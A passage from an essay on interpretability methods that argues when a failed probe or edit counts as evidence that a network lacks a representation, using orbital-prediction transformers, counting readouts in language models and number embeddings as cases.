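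Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbital network didn't represent positions accurately. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. A linear probe on the token embeddings recovered the coordinate with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argued that a network without accurate positions can't compute distances, and so can't compute forces.

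But this argument also relies on a failed probe. The coordinates ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units, so an R² of 0.86 means typical errors of about 11 units, twice Jupiter's distance from the sun. The network's accurate predictions suggest that it represents the planets' positions much more precisely than that, perhaps nonlinearly or in later layers.

Their new experiments are more informative. They trained transformers on exact coordinates for a single planet and varied how many past positions the network could see:

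| Positions the network could see | R² for the shape and orientation of the orbit | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, because it seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, and the second Newtonian. In these simulations, the two descriptions contain the same information. The sun's pull was the same for every orbit, so a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse. The ellipse, together with the planet's place on it and direction of travel, determines the force. Someone who probed the first network only for force would have found a high but imperfect score, and might have concluded that the network represented the orbit only roughly. In fact, it had a nearly exact description in other coordinates.

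Liu and colleagues accept the narrower negative result that predicting orbits well doesn't by itself lead a transformer to represent force. Their own networks represented force precisely only with very short contexts. Their reply doesn't show that the original network stored ellipses, because they trained new networks on simpler data. Running Vafa and colleagues' test on the Keplerian network would show whether a network can fail the test despite having a nearly exact description of the orbit.

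### What makes a negative result strong?

The strongest negative results hold whichever coordinates a probe tests. If a memory can reliably take only four values, it can't represent all seven beliefs in the six-growl game, however it encodes them. The limit has to come from noise or rounding, not from the number of units.

A more direct approach is to compare the network's states after two histories that should lead to different beliefs. If the states are the same to within the network's noise, no probe can distinguish the histories. In a transformer, the comparison must include the activations at earlier positions.

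Behaviour can also provide evidence that doesn't depend on coordinates. In the six-growl game, raising the penalty to 1,000 after the last growl makes the best action for a lead of 2 different from the best action for a lead of 4. If an agent understands the new penalty and still acts the same way for both leads, it isn't acting on the difference between the two beliefs.

When a model's answers don't reflect a difference, that difference may still be present in its activations. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked language models to count identical items. Beyond a certain length, the answers were usually wrong. Yet in five of the six models whose activations they examined, a linear readout from an early layer kept rising with the true count, at 0.3 to 0.5 times its rate below that length, so those models still had information about the count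 that their answers didn't reflect.

Failed edits need the same caution. When Dai and Fan changed the count readout at the final token, the answer almost never changed. But shifting it across all item positions in the middle layers changed the answer in three of the six models. Editing only the final token would have suggested that these three models did not use the readout.

Without such evidence, an investigator can list the plausible coordinates in advance and test them all. A failure is weaker evidence if the list may be incomplete. Suppose the belief, if present, has a 10% chance of being in a form that nobody listed. The probes then have at most a 90% chance of detecting it, and in the opening example their failure can't lower the probability that the network holds the belief below 0.30 without other grounds for doubt. The probes should also succeed on a network known to hold the belief,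 because otherwise their failure may only mean that they had too little data.

### Can "wrong coordinates" excuse any failure?

Someone who claims that a network has a belief can always explain a failed probe by saying that the network represents the belief in other coordinates. If they don't say which coordinates, the failure is as likely under their claim as it would be if the network lacked the belief, so it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, and adding this explanation doesn't raise it. To support the claim, they must say which coordinates the network uses and predict a result that nobody has yet checked.

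The relabelling of the Othello board met this standard, because it predicted that simple edits would change the network's moves. Levy and Geva's work on digits met it in part, because their edits usually failed but worked more often than the alternatives. The research institute IAIFI describes a similar test on a transformer trained on harmonic oscillators, such as a weight on a spring. The researchers proposed that the network represents the matrix exponential, which is used to calculate the oscillator's later state from its current one. When they edited that representation, the network's predictions moved in the direction given by the formula.

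Signs of structure in the activations aren't enough without such a prediction. The number embeddings of many language models contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. If a probe for the last digit fails, these patterns don't show that the network stores the digit in another form. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM and a transformer on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had the stronger pattern of period 10, yet a linear probe for the last digit was at chance on them. On the transformer's embeddings, a linear probe scored 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The same patterns appear in how often each number occurs in the text, so a vector that recorded only how common a number is would have them too.

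OLMo 2 32B's embeddings may store exact values in some unknown form, but no probe result supports that yet. The model's accurate arithmetic shows only that it can distinguish the numbers. Each number's vector could be an arbitrary label whose value the later layers look up.
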